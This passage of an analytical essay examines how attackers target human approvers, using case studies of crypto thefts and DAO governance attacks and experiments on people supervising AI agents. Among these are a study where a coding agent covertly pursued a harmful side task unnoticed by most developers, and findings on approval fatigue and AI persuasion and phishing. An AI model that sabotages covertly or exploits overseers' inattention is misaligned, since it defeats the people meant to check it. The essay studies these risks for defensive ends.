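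The Bybit, Drift and KelpDAO cases are less clear, because contracts did guard the money. The Bybit attackers knew those contracts well enough to write a replacement for the program that governed the wallet. The group that attacked Binance also wrote and tested a contract. These attackers could probably have exploited a serious bug if they had found one, so it is plausible that good code kept them targeting staff. But they may equally have stuck to a method that had worked for them for years.

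The KelpDAO theft comes closest to showing that attackers chose their route based on the code. A bridge's verifier settings are usually open to inspection, so the attackers could have learned in advance that they needed to corrupt only one verifier. That would fit the models in which attackers see the defences and choose the weakest route. But we still wouldn't know what they would have done if the bridge had required three verifiers.

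Better investigations might not settle the matter, because anyone can copy a public blockchain's state to a private computer and test exploits there without leaving a trace. The most useful evidence would come from inside the groups, for instance from a defector or a seized computer.

### How far case reports can be trusted

These five cases are known in detail because they were huge, and ordinary thefts rarely get a forensic investigation. We can therefore learn a lot from these cases about how the richest targets lose money, but very little about how often attackers go after people in general.

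The victims also wrote much of the record of these thefts. In its report, Binance emphasises how sophisticated the attackers were. That may well be true, but it is also the explanation that does a company least harm. LayerZero wrote the main account of a theft in which its own signing service confirmed a false message, and it benefits if readers focus on KelpDAO's choice of a single verifier. After the Bybit theft, the wallet provider stressed that its smart contracts had no flaw, while Bybit's outside investigators traced the break-in to the wallet provider. Both statements can be true, and each suited the company that published it.

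Investigators also introduce a bias by working backwards from the theft until they find an entry point. Any large company has employees who have opened something they shouldn't have, so accounts of a theft tend to begin with a deceived employee, even if the attackers had other ways in and the decisive weakness was a permission that somebody forgot to revoke. Sky Mavis could have prevented the Ronin loss by revoking that permission, even after the engineer's computer was infected.

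Most importantly, case reports leave out nearly all failed attacks. If a signer becomes suspicious and hangs up, there is usually nothing to report. Binance's figure of 57 is unusual, but even in that case we don't know how many employees the attackers approached, how many replied, or how many refused to run the code. Without those numbers, nobody can say whether deceiving staff succeeds one time in ten or one time in a thousand.

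### Where people stood in each theft

The distinction between deceived approvers, staff who serve as a way in, and misused signing machines divides the cases like this:

| Theft | Deceived approver | Staff member as a way in | Misused signing machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, $624m | None | Sky Mavis engineer | Five of nine validators |
| Bybit, $1.46bn | Bybit's signers | Developer at the wallet provider | None |
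| Drift, $285m | Two of five signers | The signers themselves | None |
| KelpDAO, $292m | None | LayerZero developer | LayerZero's signing service |
| Binance, $6.34bn | None | Binance engineers | Hot-wallet signing service |

If approvers had read more carefully, they could have prevented at most the Bybit and Drift thefts, which account for 19% of the money. Leaving out Binance raises their share to 66%, so a ranking of these problems by value depends heavily on that one incident in October. The other three thefts involved no approver who could have been trained. The deceived employees could have been more cautious about job offers and downloads, but that is a different skill from checking a transaction.

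The Binance case can be used to argue both for and against human control. The attackers got in through engineers, which could be a reason to want fewer people in critical systems. But these engineers built and maintained the automated system that had replaced payment approvers, and any such system needs people with that kind of access. Removing the approvers shifted the attackers' attention to the engineers, who had more power over the money and no transaction in front of them to question.

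Without an approver at Binance, the attackers could also work much faster. At Bybit they had to wait for the exchange to schedule a transfer, and then they emptied one wallet. At Binance they chose when to act and took assets from roughly ten blockchains, most of them within twenty minutes. Even an approver who signs whatever appears on the screen forces an attacker to wait for an occasion and prepare a convincing request each time. If Binance's service had needed a person's consent before signing anything other than an ordinary customer payment, the attackers would have had to explain why a wallet should hand over control of itself. They might have managed it, as they did at Bybit, but they would have had to deceive one more person after the exchange's alarms had already gone off.

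## Attacks on governance votes

The attackers deceived at least one person in all five of those thefts, but an attacker can sometimes win a governance vote without deceiving anybody, by buying votes. Projects that govern themselves by such votes are called decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Anyone can buy their tokens on an exchange, and each token usually counts as one vote.

*On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran et al., 2026) examines how 48 large DAOs on Ethereum handle each stage of a vote, from proposal to execution. In half of them, members vote on the blockchain and code carries out the result. In the other half, members vote on a separate website and people, usually the signers of a multisig, carry out the result. Those signers can refuse to execute a malicious proposal, but code executes whatever passes. Nine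 of the DAOs that vote on the blockchain have no delay between approval and execution.

A quorum, the minimum number of votes a proposal needs, is meant to stop a few people from deciding for everyone. But few members vote, so quorums tend to be low. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) found that on average only 5% of all tokens took part in recent votes at the DAOs it studied. Voting on a blockchain requires a fee, and *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (Dotan, Yaish and colleagues, 2023) found that people vote less when fees rise. Someone with $100 of tokens will almost never change a result, so even a small fee is a good reason not to vote.

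### Borrowed votes: Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk issued a digital token, the Bean, that was meant to be worth a dollar. People who deposited assets with the project received voting power. An emergency rule let a proposal take effect just 24 hours after submission if two-thirds of the votes supported it.

According to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, the code checked that the proposal was still open, that a day had passed and that the two-thirds majority existed. It didn't check how long the voters had held their votes. Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability* describes this flaw as counting voting power at the moment of execution instead of using an earlier snapshot.

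That made it possible to win with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. The lender needs no collateral, because the whole transaction fails if the money doesn't come back. The attacker submitted two proposals on 16 April, waited a day and then borrowed about $1 billion. This gave the attacker more than 78% of the votes for the length of one transaction, which was long enough to pass a proposal that handed over the deposits. Users lost about $77 million. (Estimates of around $180 million include Beans, which lost most of their value after the attack.)

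The 24-hour wait gave people time to look at the proposals, and the founders did. According to Beanstalk's published notes from a town hall held on the day of the theft, these were the first proposals the development team hadn't known about in advance. Both seemed to donate Beans to Ukraine. The founders found this odd but "didn't think much of it".

The attacker cast the votes that passed the proposal, so no voter had to be deceived. The attacker did deceive the founders. The proposal didn't need their approval but, like overseers, they had to be kept from intervening. The team paused Beanstalk soon after the theft, so it could probably have done so the day before. But that would only have bought time to repair the rule, which was the real weak point. Benjamin Weintraub, one of the founders, said of the missing protection that "it's not technically hard to fix", according to TechTarget's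 *Cryptocurrency theft leaves Beanstalk Farms future in doubt*.

Beanstalk is therefore a poor example of attackers moving to people. The attacker exploited a flaw in the program's logic, and a better audit might have prevented the theft. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that the audit firm, Omniscia, said the exploited code differed from what it had audited, while the founders replied that the emergency rule had been there since launch. The case also complicates Beyer's statistics, which count attacks on governance votes as "human-vector" thefts. If he included Beanstalk at $182 million, it makes up more than a third of that category in 2022.

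The emergency rule had existed for eight months without trouble. According to the founders, outsiders then became able to get more voting power at short notice. In the week before the attack, depositors had moved far more of their assets into pools where anyone could trade for them, and these pools now held enough to give someone two-thirds of the votes. This made the rule dangerous even though nobody had changed it, and an attacker noticed within days. Models in which attackers see the defences assume that attackers are this alert.

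Beanstalk then ended on-chain voting and gave control to a multisig wallet, which requires approval from five of its nine signers. Beanstalk's *Disclosures* warn that eight of the signers are anonymous and that nothing guarantees they will carry out what members vote for. Attackers can no longer exploit the voting rule, but anyone who wants to rob Beanstalk through its governance now has a reason to target the signers.

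### A misleading proposal: Tornado Cash, May 2023

Tornado Cash mixes different people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In May 2023, holders of its TORN token approved a proposal that supposedly penalised participants who cheated. Its author presented it as a copy of an upgrade that members had already accepted, but The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports that it contained one extra function.

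Unchained cites a researcher known as samczsun, who said the attacker used a function called emergencyStop, which sounds like a safety feature. After the vote, the attacker replaced the approved program with one that gave them 1.2 million votes, enough to control the DAO.

The vote gave weaker protection than a signature, which fixes a transaction's exact contents, because voters approved a program that its author could still replace. Most voters presumably trusted the proposal's description. They could have found the extra function by comparing the proposal with the earlier one, but they would also have had to understand what the function made possible.

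This is much closer to the Bybit theft than to Beanstalk because, as at Bybit, approvers consented to something they misunderstood. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that DAOs generally have no guarantee that a proposal's description matches its code. The voting website can also be wrong. For nearly four months in 2021, a bug on Tally, a widely used voting website, turned some votes against proposals into votes in favour. People had trouble noticing because they were again blind signing transactions that were hard to read.

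The attacker took 483,000 TORN. *Explained* (Behnke, 2023) values the tokens at about $2.17 million, but *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (The Block, 2023) reports that the attacker sold most of them for about $890,000. On 26 May, the DAO passed the attacker's proposal to return control by 517,000 votes to none. The members were lucky that the attacker offered this, because they no longer had the votes to take control back themselves.

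The Tornado Cash attack fits the idea of displacement well in one respect, because the attacker got past the people who approved changes instead of finding a bug in the mixing service. But no account shows that the attacker looked for such a bug first. The proceeds of roughly $1 million would barely cover the $1 million that deception costs in the treasury example, but copying a proposal, adding a function and buying some TORN must have cost much less.

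### Accumulated votes: Compound, July 2024

Compound is a lending service whose members vote with a token called COMP. In July 2024, a group called the Golden Boys, led by a large trader known as Humpy, asked Compound for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, to place for a year in goldCOMP, a product the group had designed. Proposal 289, preserved in Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), presents this as a way for COMP holders to earn a return. Two earlier versions of the proposal had failed.

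Members had from Thursday to Sunday to vote. With 34 minutes left, the proposal had fewer than 120,000 votes in favour. Another 563,591 then arrived, and it passed by 682,191 to 633,636. Rekt's *The Humpy Dance* notes that only 57 addresses took part. Pahari and colleagues trace the late votes to 29 wallets that had accumulated COMP over four months, mostly through exchanges.

The votes cast amounted to about 13% of COMP's total supply of 10 million. Votes against from another 0.5% of supply would have defeated the proposal. Turnout was still unusually high for Compound, which averaged about 5% of supply in the votes that Feichtinger and colleagues sampled.

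The opponents were also paying attention. People on Compound's forum thought the group had around 325,000 votes, and opponents cast almost twice that number. But they had underestimated the group by half, and because voting closed at a fixed time, they found out when it was nearly too late to respond. Three of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined extend voting when a proposal reaches its quorum late, which would probably have saved Compound. Compound was vulnerable because its voting rule made absence dangerous and because opponents misjudged the group's strength.

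Whether this was an attack is disputed. The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* reports that Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, linked several accounts that were buying COMP to proposals that would benefit goldCOMP. Pahari and colleagues call it an attack and mention the strong opposition on the forum. But the group bought its votes openly enough for others to notice, made its request publicly, and won the vote, which was the only measure of members' wishes that the contract used.

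This doesn't look like an ordinary theft, because the COMP that the group had bought was worth more than the grant, around $27 million at about $48 per token. The group still owned those tokens after the vote, and critics feared that the grant would give Humpy enough additional COMP to influence later votes. If the group could have voted with all the additional COMP too, it would have had nearly 1.2 million votes, close to twice as many as the opposition it had just defeated.

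The two sides settled within days. Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers* reports that Humpy's group cancelled the proposal in return for a programme that would pay 30% of Compound's reserves to people who lock up COMP. CoinDesk's *COMP Token Rises as Whale Backs Down on Supposed 'Governance Attack'* (2024) reports that the DAO would control the programme and that COMP rose 5.6% to $51.27. The group gave up the grant but won a concession for COMP holders, and it was one of the largest. Compound later appointed someone with the power to veto proposals.

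Hardened code probably had little to do with any of this. Accumulating tokens for four months takes money and patience, but not the skills needed to exploit code.

### How low turnout lowers the price of control

In July 2026, an attacker bought control of BonkDAO, which managed a treasury of the cryptocurrency BONK. The attacker's proposal promised reform, but its list of actions included a transfer of 4.43 trillion BONK. Rekt's *BonkDAO* reports that the proposal was public for six days. Seven wallets voted, while more than 18,000 members did not. The tokens, worth about $19 million, left the treasury as soon as the vote closed.

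The quorum was 879.95 billion BONK, or 1% of a supply of about 88 trillion. The attacker spent about $4.4 million on 882 billion BONK, which is roughly $0.000005 each. To win, an attacker needs slightly more than the quorum or slightly more than the votes against, whichever is larger:

cost = price × max(quorum, votes against)

At that price the treasury was worth $22 million, and turnout among opponents would have changed the cost of winning as follows:

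| Share of supply voting against | BONK needed | Cost | Cost as a share of the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008% (actual) | 0.88 trillion | $4.4m | 20% |
| 2% | 1.76 trillion | $8.8m | 40% |
| 5% | 4.4 trillion | $22m | 99% |
| 10% | 8.8 trillion | $44m | 199% |

The last column doesn't depend on the token's price, because the treasury and the votes were both in BONK. The treasury held about 5% of the supply and the quorum was 1%, so the treasury was worth about five times the minimum outlay. Only a higher quorum or more opposition could have changed that ratio.

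These costs are rough estimates. Buying trillions of tokens would push up the price, so the figures in the lower rows are probably too low. But an attacker can sell the tokens after the vote, and this one began doing so about an hour later. If the price had fallen by 10% in the meantime, the net cost of the votes would have been about $0.4 million plus fees. The initial outlay is also uncertain. COIN360 reports that Chainalysis estimated one wallet acquired $8 million of BONK, some of it borrowed.

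A DAO becomes far cheaper to take over when its token has lost its value but it still controls other assets. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* reports that in 2026 someone spent $20,200 on the token of Neutron, a blockchain that was already being wound down, and won a vote over applications that held $9.5 million. That August, an attacker took about $8.5 million from the lending platform Term Finance. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M after attacker buys control* (2026), an automated news summary, puts the cost of the votes at about $951.

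At these prices, an attacker would prefer buying votes to finding bugs even if the code had never been audited, so the thefts can be explained without displacement. Feichtinger and colleagues found that audits report almost exclusively flaws in code, although only 9 of the 28 real incidents they studied used such a flaw and 14 involved control of tokens. Owners have hardened the code more than the voting, but we can't tell from this whether the people buying votes would otherwise have exploited code.

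It is also unclear how quickly attackers find such bargains. Rekt says more than 800 DAOs use the same voting platform as BonkDAO with the same 1% quorum, and most have presumably never lost a treasury this way. Many may have nothing worth taking. In the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues examined, the treasury, excluding the DAO's own tokens, was rarely worth more than the active votes.

### Absent members and emergency powers

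BonkDAO's members were formally approvers, since nothing could leave the treasury without a vote. But one buyer could meet the quorum alone, so a proposal would pass unless enough members voted against it. In practice, this made the members overseers, who had to step in to stop a transfer. The same could happen on any committee where a few members can act for the rest.

The misleading pitch mattered less than it did at Tornado Cash, because the attacker didn't need other people's votes. The pitch only had to be dull enough that nobody read on. Voting records are public, so an attacker can check how attentive a DAO's members are before attacking. In 2023, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months to Synthetify, a nearly abandoned project on Solana. Nobody else voted on any of them, and the attacker then passed a proposal that took the project's funds. The earlier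 proposals could also have warned the members if any had been paying attention.

Raising the quorum makes a DAO more expensive to control, but it can also stop the DAO from deciding anything. In October 2026, the lending project Abracadabra passed a proposal to close down only on the second attempt, after cutting the quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million. Harrison (2026), in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol*, values 300 million tokens at about $26,000. A body whose members no longer take part may have to choose between a quorum it can't reach and one that is cheap for an attacker to buy.

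A few attentive people can protect a DAO even when many voters are absent. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) says that members of another project, Reserve, noticed a proposal almost identical to BonkDAO's and voted it down within 24 hours. (Hypernative sells monitoring, and Reserve was a customer.) Pahari and colleagues studied ten attempts to win votes by acquiring tokens. Five failed, each time because someone trusted could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. In one of the successful attacks, someone trusted also had a veto but didn't use it.

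Emergency powers are a particular problem because they let anyone who captures them skip the slow steps that often protect against bad decisions. Beanstalk's emergency rule shortened the wait to a day, and the security council that attackers deceived at Drift could act with two signatures and no delay.

But defenders sometimes need that speed. After the Neutron vote, validators halted Neutron and the much larger Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain that stayed down for about 24 hours. They also moved 1.73 million of the Hub's tokens from the attacker's wallet to a multisig run by a group of companies. The attacker kept $1.8 million of the $9.5 million. The response worked because a small group could stop an entire blockchain and take tokens from a wallet without the owner's key. Anyone who deceived enough of that group could do the same to other users.

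## Experiments on people who approve AI agents' actions

Reports of thefts leave out nearly all the requests that people refused, so they can't show how reliable approvers are. In an experiment, researchers choose the requests and can count refusals as well as approvals.

### Three ways of asking for permission

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who didn't work in software supervise a simulated AI agent through one day of errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond those tasks. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

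One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. "Ask" meant that the agent would stop and request permission.

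| Design | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the worst protection, even though people write them calmly and in advance. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

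Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, which left the decision to the participant, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The agent attempted 245 overreach actions in this group, seven for each of 35 people. The rules blocked 31 of them and allowed 15. The other 199 were referred to the participants, who approved 133. Participants had therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

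People also approved actions they had recently said they didn't want. Before the simulated day, participants answered questions about similar actions, and 17 of the 35 rule writers later approved at least one action to which they had answered "never". They may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the details, but stating a preference in advance did little to stop them from approving.

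It's unclear why the rule writers approved so much. Selection explains some of it, because anyone strongly opposed to an action could write "never" and get no prompt about it, so the people who still answered those prompts were more permissive. But the 39.6% includes the actions that the rules blocked, so selection can't explain why the group as a whole blocked less. Tiredness doesn't explain it well either, since the group with the most prompts blocked the most. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already been careful, but this can't be tested with Yan's data.

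Assignment to groups wasn't fully random, because Yan recruited the last participants only for the rules group. Among participants recruited earlier, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved each action was larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of these participants wrote rules.

A bigger difficulty is that overreach needn't be harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Every rule writer who was prompted about the call approved it, as did 88% of the people who reviewed each action, and many users would welcome it. Excluding the call lowers the approval rate for overreach from 40% to 32% among those who reviewed each action, and from 67% to 61% among the rule writers. The actions were also imaginary, and people might take more care with their own bank accounts.

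The automated review group most closely resembles the two-safeguard system of a program and an approver. Its program caught every overreach action and referred it to a person, but people let 46% of these actions through. Improving the program's detection of overreach would not have blocked any more of them.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. The company blames "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* treats the 93% figure as an admission that human approval isn't working.

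The approval rate alone can't show how attentive users are. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and somebody who clicks yes without reading approves 100%. Users who approve 93% or 97% would be refusing more requests than the perfect reviewer. To judge their attention, we need to know how many requests deserved a refusal and whether users refused those requests.

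Anthropic reports that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They seem to pay more attention to plans, where an objection can change the direction of the work, than to individual commands.

People also supervise agents in ways other than approving prompts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes company data in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. Resilient Cyber puts the share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically at about 20% for newcomers and over 40%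 for experienced users. Users can therefore consider fewer individual approvals while supervising more actively in other ways.

To find out whether people read permission prompts, a researcher has to plant a request they should refuse. Anthropic had an outside firm do this with 1,053 paid testers. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, which confirmed the suspicion about inattention, at least for these testers.

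Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been approving commands quickly from the start.

An attacker who can control how many requests a person sees could exploit that person's fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires, and argues that referring too many actions to that reviewer can make a system less safe and leave it open to flooding. In a real case of flooding, an Uber contractor eventually accepted one of a long run of login requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues from research on automation that people who rely on it for long periods also lose the skills they need to supervise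 it. That would affect even a well-rested approver, but this is a position paper and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of work.

### Does a person add anything to an automated check?

Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to its automated check, which blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, but allowed six that they stopped.

By these figures, requiring both the check and the tester to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check caught but only six, or about 5%, of the 116 that it missed. Six cases are very few, but the pattern makes sense, because a command that looks harmless to a program may well look harmless to a person too. An attacker who gets past a hardened program with a convincing request may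 then find the approver easier than usual to convince.

The automated mode also concentrates difficult cases on the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is sensible, because an agent that keeps running into blocks may need guidance. But the user then has to decide when something has already gone wrong several times, and after a long period without practice.

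Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated mode the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers worked in an artificial environment, had nothing of their own to lose, and knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 risky actions from real sessions, and Anthropic said then that switching to it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

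### Mistakes that look like finished work

Approvers often have to judge a result that seems complete. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made a mistake that caused the automatic checks to fail in two others, and made a mistake that the checks didn't catch in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants beforehand that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

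People readily noticed the mistakes that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 mistakes that did not (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so asking approvers whether they were sure would have revealed little.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many they fixed. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent mistake and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so we can't conclude that slower reviewers catch more.

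The timing of the mistakes made more difference. When a silent mistake came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed one of 11. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for that. If the result holds up, a visible failure makes people careful for minutes rather than hours, and an adversary who can choose when to make a request would benefit from waiting until some time after the last one.

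Other experiments also suggest that preventing bad actions is easier than getting people to stop them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent that operates websites, with 48 participants and live web pages. Plan-based strategies reduced how often the agent did something problematic, but they did less to help people intervene successfully once a problematic action was visible. Participants had controls for intervening, but they had to recognise when a decision was needed.

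In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers redesigned the display that people used to look for an agent's errors. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly improved, so confidence again seems to be a poor guide to accuracy.

Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Even if users reject 39% of Claude's plans after reading them properly, they may still be unprotected if the agent departs from a plan they approved. Voters who rely on a proposal's description run the same risk.

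Practitioners' accounts of their own habits fit these results fairly well. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They said they consider how risky an action is, whether it fits the task and where the agent is running, and that they look less closely when they trust the agent or are short of time. They were less sure what agents did out of sight. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. Software that learns from these approvals could start automatically allowing actions that someone approved only because they were tired. Interviews can't measure how many bad requests people approve, and people tend to describe their more careful moments.

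### Requests that seem necessary

If an approver is paying attention, an attacker has to give them a reason to say yes. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant, partly by deciding what data it could share with other services. In a quarter of the permission questions, the assistant also asked for data it didn't need. Every question came with a warning that this might happen.

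Participants also picked out the data they thought each task required, so it is possible to compare what they believed with what they allowed:

| The data were | Participants thought they were | Share of requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | Needed | 89% |
| Unneeded | Needed | 78% |
| Unneeded | Unneeded | 38% |

People who wrongly thought the assistant needed a piece of data were twice as likely to share it as people who saw that it didn't. This is consistent with cases like Bybit's, in which signers were deceived about the transaction. The study didn't assign these beliefs at random, though, so people who find requests plausible may also be more willing to share data in general.

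In the last row, people allowed the request more than a third of the time even when they recognised that the assistant had no use for the data. They were often too cautious with social security numbers, withholding them in 46% of cases. They were least careful with data that seemed harmless and whose purpose was unclear, sharing the name of a work account in 89% of the cases where the assistant did not need it. An intruder could use such details to make a later request more convincing, much as the attackers at Binance used what they learned about an engineer's job and colleagues.

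### Deliberate deception and persuasion

In all of these studies, the unwanted action came from a mistake, from the agent doing more than it was asked, or from a command that somebody had planted without trying to disguise it. Adversaries, by contrast, choose requests because they are likely to work.

The most direct test so far is *Coding With "Enemy"* (Ye et al., 2026), in which more than 100 developers worked for about five hours with a coding agent that was secretly pursuing a harmful side task. Ninety-four percent failed to detect it. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain this, since RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* notes that 86% of participants reported a security-related background. When a second AI system warned about the harmful step, 56% accepted the code anyway (Vaughan, 2026, *Coding with the Enemy*). The warnings clearly helped, but a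 hardened monitor still depended on a person who could ignore them.

The agent in that experiment mainly had to escape notice. An attacker may also argue openly for what they want, and AI systems have become very good at this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more relevant to approvers because people had to give money rather than just report a changed opinion.

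Covert persuasion has worked much less well. In an experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot quietly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

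Neither experiment tested whether a slow campaign can win people's trust, which was the aim at Drift, rather than change their opinions. The results therefore don't show that approvers can worry about forceful pitches and ignore slow campaigns. The experiments also didn't involve people whose job was to refuse. An approver with a written policy and a colleague to consult may be harder to persuade than a member of the public with no particular stake in the question.

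Phishing trials come closer to the methods used against staff. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 participants. Of those who received messages that an AI system had researched and written without human help, 54% clicked the link. Messages by human experts did equally well, while generic phishing messages had a click rate of 12%. The trial is now two years old, and current models are much more capable. However, clicking a link is a much smaller step than approving a payment or running a stranger's program. Still, if AI can match an expert's success rate without taking up the expert's time, attackers can approach many more people, including those who previously guarded too little to justify the effort.

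### Why repeated attempts matter

Cheap attempts change what counts as a reliable approver. Suppose a reviewer stops 90% of harmful requests, which is far better than most of the people in these experiments managed. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts fails every time with probability 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. So the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

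The same calculation for other reviewers gives:

| Harmful requests stopped | At least one of 1 gets through | At least one of 3 | At least one of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 60% | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| 13.6% | 86% | 99.7% | Nearly 100% |

The third row uses a blocking rate close to that of Yan's best group, and the last row uses the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. To keep the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds down to 10%, a reviewer has to have about a 99% chance of stopping each one.

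Real attempts are rarely independent. If nine reviewers in ten always see through a certain trick and the tenth always falls for it, an attacker who tries it ten times on one randomly chosen reviewer has the same 10% chance of success as an attacker who tries it once. Attackers can improve their odds by varying the trick or the reviewer. Reviewers may also become more suspicious after catching one attempt, as the programmers did after a visible failure, or more tired, as the testers seem to have done. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can keep trying after every refusal, which is realistic only if nobody investigates why the first request appeared.

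No group in these experiments came close to the 99% reliability that would make deception unprofitable at the $100 million treasury. Their success rates may not apply to the treasury's signers, who handle fewer requests and know that a mistake could cost a fortune. But nobody spent months preparing to deceive the participants, as an attacker might with signers. The results don't show what an attack on signers would achieve, but they give no reason to expect human approval to deter a capable attacker who can no longer exploit the code.

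### What the experiments leave untested

Few researchers have studied adversaries who target the approver. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on websites with manipulative designs, notes that earlier work on supervising such agents had not examined hostile or deceptive environments. *AI Watchdog* (2026) comes closer to the problem by measuring how often people go along with decisions that a manipulative chatbot steers them towards. But those people are making their own choices in a conversation rather than judging someone else's request, as an approver must.

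None of these experiments tests whether attackers turn to human approvers when automated safeguards improve. Yan added an automated review, but the agent attempted the same seven overreach actions as before. Anthropic gave the testers and the automated check the same planted commands. A real attacker who met a better check might rewrite the request for the person who sees it next, or might look for another victim. With a fixed list of requests, researchers can measure how weak the approver is, but they can't learn whether attackers would switch to exploiting that weakness.

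A suitable experiment would need people to play the attackers. Researchers could pay teams to get a harmful but simulated action past an agent's safeguards, and give each team a limited number of hours to divide between fooling the automated check and fooling the approver. Half the teams would face an ordinary check and half a hardened one. If hardening moves attackers to people, the teams facing the hardened check should spend more hours on the approver and succeed there more often. If those teams mostly gave up or kept working on the check, the route-choice model would be wrong about them. The researchers would also have to let teams leave early with some of their pay. Otherwise, teams that wanted to quit would have to keep attacking either the check or the approver, and the experiment would find displacement whether or not it happens outside the laboratory.

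## Threats to the people who oversee AI, and how far the blockchain record applies

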